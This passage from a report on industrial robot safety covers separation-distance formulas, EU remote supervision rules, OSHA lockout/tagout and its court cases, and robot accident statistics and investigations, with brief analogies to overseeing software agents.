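Speed and separation monitoring makes the check for automatic resumption continuous instead of yes-or-no. The robot adjusts its speed to its distance from the nearest person and stops before that person can reach it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows down when she enters the middle one and stops when she enters the inner one. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the robot can resume once she has retreated far enough if the system can measure her position continuously.

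ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO has now largely merged into ISO 10218-2, explains how to calculate a sufficient distance. With constant approach speeds, the formula is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the arm takes to stop, and B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification sets v_h to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

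Suppose that the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, C and Z add up to 0.2 m, and the arm brakes evenly. These figures are invented for illustration:

- At 1 m/s, with 0.4 seconds to stop, S = 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.30 m.
- At 0.25 m/s, with 0.1 seconds to stop, S = 0.32 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.20, or about 0.56 m.

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance. Slowing the robot helps mainly because a slower arm stops sooner, so the person has less time to approach.

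The distance required for a restart depends on the speed the robot is about to reach. With these figures, it could move at 0.25 m/s once the person is more than 0.56 m away, but would have to wait until she is 1.30 m away to return to 1 m/s. A designer would normally add a margin, because a person standing at the boundary could make the robot start and stop repeatedly.

The calculation's accuracy depends on its stopping figures. Hartmann and colleagues report that, unless a robot has safety functions that limit its stopping time and distance, manufacturers must measure both at 33, 66 and 100 percent of speed, load and extension. The 2025 edition extends these measurements to category 2 stops, which lead to monitored standstill.

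Cautious assumptions also waste production time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute unnecessary halts to assumptions such as a constant human speed. Their method also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot would come during a worst-case stop. They tested two versions in simulation and on a real arm. The version that adjusts the robot's speed and limits its detours had a 63 percent lower mean path error than the other, but this figure does not include a comparison with the standard industrial method. Other researchers calculate every position the person and the robot could reach in the time available. *A General Safety Framework* reports that such methods let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as the system continuously measures the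 person's pose. If the tracking fails, that distance may no longer be enough.

### Remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery

A driverless vehicle can endanger people wherever it goes, unlike a robot behind a fence. The rule for such machines in Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is the closest European machinery law comes to addressing a developer who leaves an agent working overnight.

The rule concerns mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the machine performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets a human supervisor receive information remotely. Because the supervisor does not have to watch all the time, the information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and position, and include a warning when a present or imminent danger requires intervention.

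The supervisory function lets the supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and state. The supervisor can start it remotely only if the protective devices are operational and the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, either directly or indirectly, such as through a camera. This extends the reset rule to remote operation, where a camera can replace the view of the cell from the reset button. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

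The requirement applies from 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces the directive, which does not require this function. It does not cover a robot arm bolted to the floor. An arm on a driverless platform falls under two sets of rules, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-1) covers the arm but excludes hazards from the platform's movement.

The regulation sets no time limit for a supervisor to answer a warning. The machine has to handle anything urgent, since its control system must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order. If a supervisor orders a start without noticing a person in front of the vehicle, the vehicle's protective functions must still prevent a collision.

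## Lockout/tagout: cutting power before maintenance

A technician replacing a worn gearbox doesn't need the robot to move, so she has no reason to rely on slow motion or on electronics that hold a powered arm still. For this kind of job, American law normally requires her to disconnect the robot from its energy sources and lock them off. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, first appeared in OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). It covers servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start or release of stored energy could injure someone.

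Under the rule, an authorized employee is someone who locks out a machine to work on it, and an affected employee is someone who operates the machine or works in the area. Employers must train both, but only the authorized employees doing the work may apply the locks.

### The lockout sequence

The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2020) contains the full rule and, in an appendix, a sample procedure. Suppose that the worn gearbox is in the shoulder of a large robot with an electrical supply, a compressed-air line to its gripper, and a heavy arm that would fall if nothing held it. The rule and the appendix together give this sequence:

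1. **Prepare.** Before anyone turns the robot off, the technician must know what kinds of energy it holds, how much, and how to control each one. Here they are electricity, compressed air and the weight of the arm.
2. **Notify.** She tells the affected employees that she is about to lock the robot out.
3. **Shut down.** She uses the normal stopping procedure, so that the stop itself doesn't create a hazard such as a dropped load.
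4. **Isolate.** She opens the main disconnect switch and closes the air valve.
5. **Lock.** She puts her own lock on the switch and another on the valve, so that both stay in the off position.
6. **Release stored energy.** She bleeds the air left in the line, lets the capacitors discharge, and lowers or props the arm. If pressure could build up again, she has to keep checking until the work is finished.
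7. **Verify.** She makes sure that nobody is exposed and then tries to start the robot with its normal controls. If it stays still, she returns the controls to off and begins work.

Trying to start the robot can show a technician that she has locked the wrong switch, such as the one for the neighbouring cell, or missed a second source of power. But when the gate is open, the restart interlock keeps the robot still even if the power is on, so a failed start doesn't show that the power is off. The appendix also allows other tests, and measuring the voltage on the motor side of the disconnect switch would avoid this problem. After trying to start the robot, she returns the controls to off, because a switch left on could start the machine as soon as the power came back.

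To return the robot to service, the technician checks that its parts are intact, no tools remain inside, and everyone is clear of the machine. She confirms that the controls are in neutral and removes her locks. She must then tell the affected employees that the locks are off before anyone starts the machine.

All the locks in a plant must share a colour, shape or size, and each must show who applied it. Nobody may use them for anything else, so a lock of that kind on a switch always means that somebody may be inside a machine. Forcing one off should take something like bolt cutters.

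A tag is much weaker than a lock because it only warns people not to operate the switch. The rule requires training in the limits of tags, including that they "may evoke a false sense of security". If a switch can take a lock, an employer may use a tag instead only by showing that workers are equally well protected, for example because someone has also removed a valve handle or part of the circuit.

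Employers must generally write the procedure down, and at least once a year an authorized employee who doesn't use that procedure must inspect how others carry it out. Employers don't need a written procedure for a machine that meets eight conditions, including having a single energy source and no stored energy that could endanger anyone. The robot in the example wouldn't meet either of these two conditions.

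### Why a mode setting is not a lockout

The rule defines an energy isolating device as one that physically prevents energy from reaching the machine, such as a circuit breaker, disconnect switch or line valve. The definition expressly excludes push buttons, selector switches and other devices in the control circuit.

In a typical motor, power runs from the main disconnect switch to the motor through a contactor, which is a heavy-duty relay. A separate control circuit, which includes the start button and the gate switch, controls when the contactor closes. Locking the start button therefore leaves the power circuit live up to the contactor.

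OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual for inspectors, lists seven ways the motor could still start. Somebody can open the enclosure and close the relay by hand. The button can malfunction, or dirt can hold it in the closed position. A loose wire can touch the enclosure, two worn wires can short together, and water or metal particles can bridge the circuit. The relay can also fail, which is especially dangerous after a jam, because a jammed motor draws a high current that can weld the relay's contacts shut, and the worker who goes in to clear the jam is relying on that relay. A gate switch has similar weaknesses because it also acts only on the control circuit.

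A robot's mode selector, even one with a key, does not isolate the robot from its power supply. Removing the key keeps the robot out of automatic mode, but the motors can still receive power in manual mode, as they do in monitored standstill. For a software agent, revoking its credentials is closer to a lockout than changing its permission mode is.

### When the work changes hands

A lock protects the person who holds its key. If six people are inside a machine and the only lock belongs to their supervisor, the other five depend on the supervisor remembering them. The rule therefore requires group procedures that protect each worker as well as a personal lock would.

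In a common arrangement, one authorized employee locks every isolating device and puts the keys in a lockbox. Each worker fastens a personal lock to the box when they start work and removes it when they stop, so nobody can reach the keys while anyone is still working. One authorized employee has primary responsibility for a set number of workers and must be able to find out who is still exposed. When several crews work on the machine, another authorized employee coordinates them.

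At a shift change, the machine is unprotected if the day worker removes her lock before the night worker applies his. The rule requires a specific procedure for an orderly transfer but leaves the details to the employer. The simplest procedure is for the night worker to add his lock before the day worker removes hers.

Some jobs require power briefly partway through. After fitting the new gearbox, the technician may want to see the shoulder turn before she replaces the covers. She has to clear away the tools, get everyone out and remove the locks before she energizes the robot and runs the test. If work remains, she must then cut off the energy and repeat the lockout, including verification, because the power has been on since the earlier check.

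The person who applied a lock normally has to remove it. Suppose that the technician goes home and forgets hers, and production is waiting. The employer may have the lock removed only under a documented procedure for which it has trained people, and which it can show to be as safe as her removing the lock herself. The procedure must include at least three things:

- The employer verifies that she is not at the facility.
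- It makes all reasonable efforts to contact her and tell her that her lock is gone.
- It makes sure that she knows this before she resumes work there.

The first check is meant to confirm that the worker who applied the lock isn't still inside the machine. An unanswered phone call doesn't rule that out, so the employer has to verify it before removing the lock. If nobody can reach her, the employer may still remove the lock, but must tell her before her next shift. Otherwise she could return to the half-finished job believing that her lock still protected her.

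Responsibility can also be unclear when two employers are involved. OSHA's manual describes a contractor who opened a boiler pipeline without verifying that its energy had been released, because she believed the host company had made it safe. Her employees were injured. The host and the contractor must tell each other about their lockout procedures, and each must protect its own employees.

### The minor servicing exception

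Locking out a machine for every small adjustment would make some kinds of production impractical. The rule therefore exempts certain minor tasks, and OSHA's *Relationship of 1910.147, The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard* explains the criteria:

- The task takes place during normal production, while the machine is doing its intended work.
- The task is routine, repetitive and integral to production. It follows established practice, recurs regularly, and is essential to the process.
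- Alternative measures protect the worker effectively.

Acceptable measures include special tools, interlocked barrier guards, and remote devices such as an oiler for lubricating parts from a distance. A control switch can also qualify if the worker doing the task has exclusive control of it. Such a switch can never serve as an energy isolating device, so the exception allows weaker protection, but only for a narrow range of tasks. If a task fails any of the criteria, the worker has to lock out the machine.

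### The jammed lubrication robot

OSHA's *Case Study 2* concerns a factory where rotating tables carried car suspension parts between robots that greased them. Each robot stood in a cage with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate turned the robots and tables off but did not isolate them from their energy sources. An employee entered a cage without locking anything out, as was usual at the plant, and tried to free a jammed robot arm. As in the reflector accident, the worker's own movement triggered a sensor, in this case a light-beam sensor. The robot cycled, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease.

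OSHA gives two reasons why the minor servicing exception does not apply. The robot was shut down, so the task did not take place during normal production, and the alternative measures did not protect the employee effectively. The shutdown matters because the exception exists for tasks that are part of running production. Once production has stopped, there is much less reason to leave the energy connected.

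The interlocked gate also could not replace a lockout, because it was part of the control circuitry and left the arm connected to its energy sources. The employer also objected to cutting the power because doing so wiped the robot's memory, and reprogramming it took a long time. OSHA replied that inconvenience does not exempt an employer from the lockout requirement. The employer could have rewired the robot to keep its memory, or reloaded the program from a second computer.

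The case study says that the rule covered the job, yet it also acknowledges that a court held the opposite.

### Is a start with a warning "unexpected"?

The court case arose from OSHA citations against General Motors (GM) over three machines at plants in Vandalia and Dayton, Ohio. GM challenged the citations before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that decides such disputes. OSHRC's decision, *Secretary of Labor v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995), depended on the meaning of "unexpected" in the rule's scope.

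Workers had serviced all three machines without locking them out. GM argued that the machines could not start unexpectedly. Opening the gate or pressing an emergency stop shut each machine down, and restarting it took eight to twelve steps. On one machine, somebody had to close every gate and press start. The robot then returned to its home position, fetched a part, carried it to the press and made several more movements before the press could move. On the machine with the grease accident, all twelve steps took place within four feet of the person inside.

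The commission sided with GM by two votes to one. It held that the rule applies only if OSHA shows that a particular machine could start, or release energy, without enough warning for the worker to get clear. OSHA's inspectors had testified that a short circuit could start two of the machines. GM's engineer said that a short circuit in this wiring would shut them down, and the judge who first heard the case gave the engineer's evidence more weight.

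The grease injury was harder to explain away, because a union safety representative testified that the employee had followed the correct procedure. GM's engineer testified that the employee must have entered without using the gate, since opening it would have stopped the machine from moving. The majority accepted the engineer's account and added that an employee who had avoided the gate would have known the machine could start at any time, so its movement could not be unexpected.

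Chairman Weisberg dissented. He pointed out that a person could climb through the gate's rails and that a worker doesn't lose the rule's protection by making a mistake. GM could have locked out the machines, and neither GM nor the employee had expected this one to move. He also objected that the majority wanted OSHA to prove the danger again for each machine. OSHA had already decided, when it wrote the rule, that powered machinery endangers the people who service it, and had linked 7.1 percent of deaths in general industry to poor control of energy.

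In July 1996 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the commission. Its ruling in *Reich v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (FindLaw) holds that "unexpected" implies surprise, and that a machine can't surprise a worker if it always gives notice before it starts. The court added that OSHA was free to broaden the rule.

The decision is a reasonable reading of one word but a weaker account of safety, because a worker can know that a machine might start at any time without expecting it to start now. GM's warnings also came from the restart sequence, so they could help only if the machine started that way. The grease unit cycled when the employee disturbed it, and no bell or moving robot arm gave her time to step away. A lock on the power supply would have protected against both a restart by a colleague and a stray signal, although someone would also have needed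 to release the pressure in the grease.

OSHA still considers the decision a misreading of the rule. In its 2008 manual, a start is unexpected unless every authorized employee has permitted it by removing a personal lock. OSHA argues that warnings shift the burden to the worker, who has to notice the signal, understand it and escape in time. The manual tells inspectors to consider background noise, poor eyesight, the chance of slipping, and whether a tool left behind in a hurried escape could fly out and hit someone.

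Later decisions have kept the exception fairly small. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHRC Confirms Per-Employee Penalties for LOTO Training Violations* (2007), OSHA inspected a GM plant in Oklahoma City after a death there in April 1991, alleged 57 violations and proposed a $2.78 million penalty. The commission allowed a separate penalty for each employee GM had failed to train. According to OSHA's manual, the commission also applied the lockout rule itself, because the switches were generally accessible and GM had not shown that a delay or an adequate warning would come before the machines moved. In another 2007 case, an employer that had left a conveyor running during servicing argued that the workers knew it was on, but the commission rejected the argument.

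OSHA also tried to remove the disputed word "unexpected" from the rule, as National Law Review's *Why Did OSHA Propose to Remove the Principle of "Unexpected Energization"* (2017) discusses. The word was still there in December 2020.

### Could a reliable control circuit replace a lock?

Many employers want to rely on safety circuits like those that guard a robot cell, which have redundant channels and constantly check for faults. The *National Law Review* article comes from lawyers who had not advised clients to rely on warnings alone. They preferred to read the GM decisions as covering reliable control circuits that effectively protect the worker.

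The main document here is Z244.1, a voluntary American standard on hazardous energy from what is now the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). Grover writes in *Better understanding hazardous energy control* that OSHA based its rule heavily on the 1982 first edition. The two have since diverged. The 2016 edition, ANSI/ASSE Z244.1, allows alternatives to lockout once an employer has assessed and documented the hazards, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2017). The committee behind the standard argues that lockout isn't always the solution because it depends on people performing it consistently. A tired technician can skip a lock, but a gate switch works whenever the gate opens, unless the switch is faulty or someone has bypassed it.

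The article *Hazardous Energy The Battle for Control in the Standards Arena* adds that the 1982 standard and OSHA's rule are both based on 1975 technology and knowledge, and that relying on them holds safety back. Much of OSHA's list of faults describes simple relay circuits, whereas a modern safety controller can detect a welded contact or a short between two wires and prevent the machine from starting.

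In a letter to the Z244 committee, OSHA (2004) called the 2003 edition of the committee's standard useful guidance but warned that it seemed to allow practices that protect workers less, including alternative methods where the law requires lockout. Following the standard does not by itself count as compliance, because OSHA never adopted it into law. In its manual, OSHA accepts that lockout may sometimes be impossible or create a greater hazard, but says that cost and inconvenience usually don't excuse an employer.

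OSHA has made at least one exception for a control circuit. In 1998 it accepted a disconnect system at Procter & Gamble as equivalent to an energy isolating device, after an analysis of possible failures showed that the system reliably kept power from the machines. Other employers have to apply for a variance, which is official permission to depart from the rule, and OSHA decides each application on its own facts.

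The Procter & Gamble case suggests that good engineering can answer the objection about faults. But a lock also stops other people from restoring the power, and even a highly reliable circuit may let a colleague at the control panel turn off the protection while somebody is inside. To replace a lock fully, the circuit would have to give each worker something like a personal key, without which nobody could restore the power.

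OSHA is now considering a change. It asked for information about computer-based controls in May 2019, and in July 2026 it planned to publish a proposed rule by November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023) gave an earlier target of August 2024, and J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) gave November 2025. It is unclear whether OSHA met the latest date.

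The official entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the plan as deregulatory. According to the entry, control-circuit devices may have become safer, and the existing rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation". The sections on alternatives, costs and risks are all marked "under development", so the conditions that a computer-based control would have to meet are still undecided. Employers' duties would not change until a final rule takes effect, so the definition that excludes push buttons and selector switches still applies.

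## Robot deaths and injuries during maintenance and restart

US injury statistics had no separate code for robots for decades, so researchers find robot accidents by searching written descriptions for words such as "robot" or "driverless". In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries this way, read the matches and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years. Layne did the study at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research institute.

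In 32 of these deaths, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions, and 17 of those specify the kind. In 12 of the 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are usually short and meant to get a stopped line running again, so the worker is close to the machine when people want to restart it.

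### Four sets of accident records

Other studies cover injuries as well as deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classifies 369 Korean accidents from government statistics and investigation reports. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses OSHA's severe injury reports. The largest set is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which uses claims to the state scheme that insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076.

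| Study | Cases | Type of record | Task or state of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 24 descriptions mention maintenance |
| Lee and colleagues | 369 | Korean accidents that injured an operator, 2009–2019 | 46% in operation, 43% in maintenance, 11% in installation or preparation |
| Sanders and colleagues | 77 | Severe US injuries, 2015–2022 | 54 accidents with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones |
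| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 | Ohio injury claims, 2001–2020 | Power on in 522, off in 202, unknown in 352 |

Lee and colleagues explain that the 46 percent of Korean accidents classed as "in operation" involved abnormal jobs rather than ordinary production. Typical examples were removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products were in good order, and dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Layne would probably have counted some of these as maintenance, so the Korean 43 percent and the American 59 percent (24 of 41) don't measure quite the same thing.

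In an older Swedish series of 36 robot-related injuries, 15 happened while people were repairing, programming or setting up a robot, and 14 happened during normal operation (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986, *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*).

The Ohio claims are weaker evidence about crushing and restart because most of them concern minor injuries. In 85 percent of the claims, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and another tenth from falls, slips and trips. The severe injuries that Sanders and colleagues studied are more relevant to the robot standards. Those involving stationary robots were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those involving mobile robots were mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

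### What the counts leave out

All these searches are limited to the details somebody wrote down. Layne's keywords did not include "manipulator", so the search could have missed a death if the description used only that word. Keywords can also produce false matches. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine workers died of natural causes, and another entry concerns someone who lost a finger while removing a tyre from a rim. Layne and the Ohio reviewers removed such cases by reading each description.

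Records of early robot-related deaths can be incomplete. Sanderson and colleagues, also at NIOSH, described a 1984 death as the first publicly documented in the United States. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot continued working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. Layne's account does not include what the worker was doing, which mode the robot was in, or whether anyone had tried to stop it.

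More detailed descriptions may explain much of the apparent increase in the share of deaths involving maintenance. The descriptions mention maintenance in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. The share that name the type of robot rose similarly, from 10 of 19 to 20 of 22, and from 2011 the census allowed much more space for text. Layne treats the maintenance figures as lower bounds because a description that doesn't mention maintenance may be incomplete.

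The coded data in Layne's study and the Ohio study don't include the robot's operating mode. Suresh and colleagues recorded whether the power was on, but a powered robot could be in automatic mode, manual mode or a monitored standstill. They couldn't determine the power state in a third of the claims, or whether the robot had a cage in 55 percent of them. These data can't show how many people were hurt just after a mode change.

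No one counts the times people enter a cell, do a job and restart the robot without harm. In the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* on a 2016 death at a car-parts plant, an administrative judge summarises the testimony of a machine operator who changed welding tips inside robot cells four or five times a day. At four times a day, one worker would make 1,000 entries in a year of 250 working days.

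Without such figures, nobody can calculate how much more dangerous maintenance is than other work near robots. Suppose maintenance takes up, say, 10 percent of the hours people spend near robots. If 59 percent of the deaths happen in those hours, the risk per hour is about 13 times as high as in the remaining hours [(59 ÷ 10) ÷ (41 ÷ 90)]. If maintenance takes up half the hours, the risk is only about 1.4 times as high. The Swedish researchers published a rate for 1977 of one accident for every 40 robots, but it doesn't separate maintenance from other work.

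Without rates, it is also hard to judge whether robots are becoming safer. Claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards played a part. That is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers, and most very large employers insure themselves, so they don't appear in the data. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, with no clear trend, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year grew about eightfold.

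The investigation reports are more useful than the counts for a comparison with software agents, because investigators record what state the machine was in, what made it move and what could have stopped it. The reports can't show how common each kind of accident is, since investigators examine only some accidents in detail.

### A death behind a safety rail

The 1984 death did not involve a restart. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a plant that cast metal parts. A hydraulic robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it into a press that trimmed the edges. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. A rail with an interlocked gate ran along the work area but left gaps of 32 inches (81 cm) at one end and 19 inches (48 cm) at the other.

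On 21 July, a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience entered the robot's work area while it was running automatically. He was carrying an air hose, so colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal from the floor. The rear of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post meant to stop the arm if it went out of control. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest.

A worker at the next machine, who couldn't see the operator, heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Colleagues tried to free him with the teach pendant but couldn't. The director of manufacturing then moved the robot with a pendant from another machine. The operator died five days later.

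A complete fence with an interlocked gate would have kept him out or stopped the robot when he entered. Without the post, he would not have been trapped at that spot. Collision detection could also have helped, and Sanderson and colleagues report that one American manufacturer had already developed a system that reversed the robot when it met an unexpected obstruction.

NIOSH recommended teaching workers, "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped." That advice applies to many of the later cases, though it would not have helped this operator, who entered while the robot was moving.

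### Sensors that started a machine

In the earlier accident, a worker cleaned a light-beam reflector, which restored the sensor's signal, and the robot resumed its program. The Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* describes a 1999 death that began when someone instead interrupted a beam.

The machine stored boxes of meat on a large carousel. When a box on a conveyor broke a light beam, a robotic platform weighing about 300 pounds (136 kg) came to collect it. A mechanic was working on one of the conveyors and had switched off its power, but the platform and the light sensors were still on. A 23-year-old carousel operator who had come to watch stepped onto a neighbouring conveyor, apparently for a better view. His foot broke the beam, and the platform descended 10 to 15 feet and crushed his skull.

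The conveyor's switch was beside the mechanic on the upper level, but the switch for the carousel and the platform was on the level below. The procedure posted on the conveyor required him to lock out both. He had made the conveyor safe to work on, but the platform could still reach where the operator was standing. Either a lockout of the whole system or a barrier between the conveyor and the platform would have prevented the death.

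The 2015 death of a warehouse worker in Washington State involved an automatic restart that worked as designed. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes a laser-guided driverless forklift in a water-bottling company's warehouse. When its sensors detected an obstacle, the forklift sounded an alarm and stopped. It resumed by itself once the obstacle was gone, unless somebody had activated the emergency stop.

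Investigators believe the worker, a 45-year-old dock coordinator, heard the alarm and tried to pull away a piece of plastic caught on the forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field. When the plastic came free, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

The manufacturer required workers to use the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. But the forklift was already standing still, so someone who didn't know or remember that rule could easily think it was safe. Requiring a manual reset after every obstacle would have kept it still, but someone would have had to go to the vehicle each time. Sensors that covered the space under the forks could have made those trips unnecessary.

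People can also accidentally start a machine with its own controls. Schoonover and colleagues describe a worker who operated a demolition robot from a remote control at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the control against the robot. The robot was not in emergency stop mode, so the bump made it move, and it pinned him against a wall, but he survived.

### Restarts with someone inside

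In one accident described in OSHA's robot chapter, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the robot's arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA lists three possible causes: missing or incorrect lockout, a switch that was too easy to operate, and a robot that moved as soon as it had power. Correcting any one of them might have prevented the injury. For example, a robot that needed a separate start command would have stayed still even after the worker tripped the switch.

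A deliberate restart is harder to guard against, because the person at the panel follows the correct steps. Sanderson and colleagues summarise four early deaths in Japan, two of which involved a restart. In one, a worker started a welding robot while another worker was still within its reach. In the other, a worker restarted a robot before he was completely clear of it, and it crushed him against a planing machine.

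SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a December 2024 accident in which an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor. The entrance sensors stopped the robot, but a co-worker who didn't know he was inside closed the door and started the robot from the control panel, killing him. The stop protected him only until somebody cleared it. Putting his own lock on the power supply would have prevented the restart, and the co-worker might have seen him if the reset control had been somewhere with a view of the whole enclosure.

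The 2016 death happened at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. A sensor fault had stopped a machine in one of the robot cells. Two supervisors and several other employees went in to find the problem, and Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator who had worked there for about three months, followed them. She was standing about a foot and a half from a supervisor when a robot arm started up and crushed her against another machine. She died the next day.

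Ajin had a written procedure for entering the cells. Workers were to put the robots in manual mode and open the rear gate, whose interlock disabled the robots. They were then to hang their personal locks on the gate so that nobody could close it. The group instead went in through the front gate, and nobody hung a lock. Light curtains protected workers who reached only partway in from the front, but Elsea was trying to clear a sensor deeper inside.

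The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports simply that one of the machines "started up". Someone may have pressed a button, or clearing the fault may have restarted the robot, as in the reflector accident. Either way, the supervisor conceded at the hearing that the arm would have stayed still if any one of them had put a lock on the open gate.

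Those locks would have prevented this restart, but they would have secured a gate switch, which the federal lockout rule does not count as an energy isolating device. Locking off the power would also have protected the group from a fault in the gate circuit.

### Worker behaviour or machine design

Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. This split depends heavily on how they sorted the cases, so it may not mean that workers cause about two-thirds of robot accidents.

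The largest group under unsafe behaviour, with 148 accidents, is access to dangerous places or parts. Such an accident requires both a person who goes in and a machine that can move while the person is there. Another 13 accidents fall under "random operation by others". For the injured worker, that is a failure to keep other people from starting the machine, and Lee and colleagues mention missing safety devices and missing work procedures as possible reasons. Yet they count troubleshooting, a human activity, among the unsafe conditions. They place each accident in only one group, although unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions can both contribute to the same accident.

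Lee and colleagues link unsafe entry to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines, and they link excessive movements to night shifts and fatigue. They examined three companies' risk assessments for robot work and found that none covered such factors. These explanations are plausible, but the study had no comparison group of uninjured workers under the same pressure, so it can't show how much these factors raised the risk.

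NIOSH and OSHA explained the 1984 death differently. NIOSH wrote that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. He had completed the manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him about going inside. OSHA's chapter describes what is evidently the same accident and lists only design faults: guarding that let a worker enter without stopping the robot, and a badly placed post.

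Both accounts are accurate, but they suggest different ways to prevent another accident. The operator had been taught the rule against entering, but he went in anyway. A fence doesn't depend on an operator's memory or mood. The employer installed one after the accident. According to the NIOSH report, it made unauthorised entry impossible, but Sanderson and colleagues say only that it made entry more difficult.

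Their wording is more realistic, and it points to the best argument for paying attention to behaviour, which is that safeguards, including lockout, work only if people use them. One of the four Japanese victims had climbed over a safety fence, and another over a conveyor. Sanderson and colleagues also report that some European countries were then using less guarding to avoid a false sense of security and encourage self-discipline, but they did not offer evidence that this reduced accidents.

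Security video from Ajin shows workers entering cells without locking out at least five times in the 15 minutes before the robot arm struck Elsea. They did so in front of supervisors, who did not intervene. Managers had been warned by email in 2014, 2015 and May 2016 that employees were skipping lockout, and according to the 2014 email, some managers condoned it. The judge was struck by how "normalized" the practice looked on the video. Blaming Elsea would overlook that she was a new employee doing what her supervisors had just done.

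Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule. The criminal court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. OSHA had separately cited the company for 51 violations. The judge upheld most of them in February 2023, with penalties of more than $1.3 million.

Investigators' recommendations can also reflect an assumption about who is to blame. After the forklift death, the Washington investigators advised employers to improve written procedures, training and spot checks. Those measures make workers more likely to remember to use the emergency stop, but the forklift would still resume by itself whenever someone forgot. The investigators did not recommend changing that feature, perhaps because they were addressing employers, who buy such vehicles but don't design them.

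The Nebraska meat packer already did much of what the Washington investigators recommended. It trained workers in lockout with a demonstration and a written test, and it had dismissed people for breaking the lockout rule, but the mechanic still left the platform powered. The state investigator's suggestions included a protective grate with a gate that would cut power to the platform when opened, and the company installed it.

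## Why people disable guards and approve prompts without reading

At Ajin, workers entered robot cells without locking out while their supervisors watched. Surveys by the German accident insurers suggest that such shortcuts are common on machines of all kinds. The surveys cover presses, lathes and milling machines rather than robots specifically, but the safeguards are much the same, mostly fences, covers and gates with switches. Coding agents in manual mode rely on approval prompts instead, and most of the evidence on how people treat these prompts comes from 2026.

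### How often workers bypass guards

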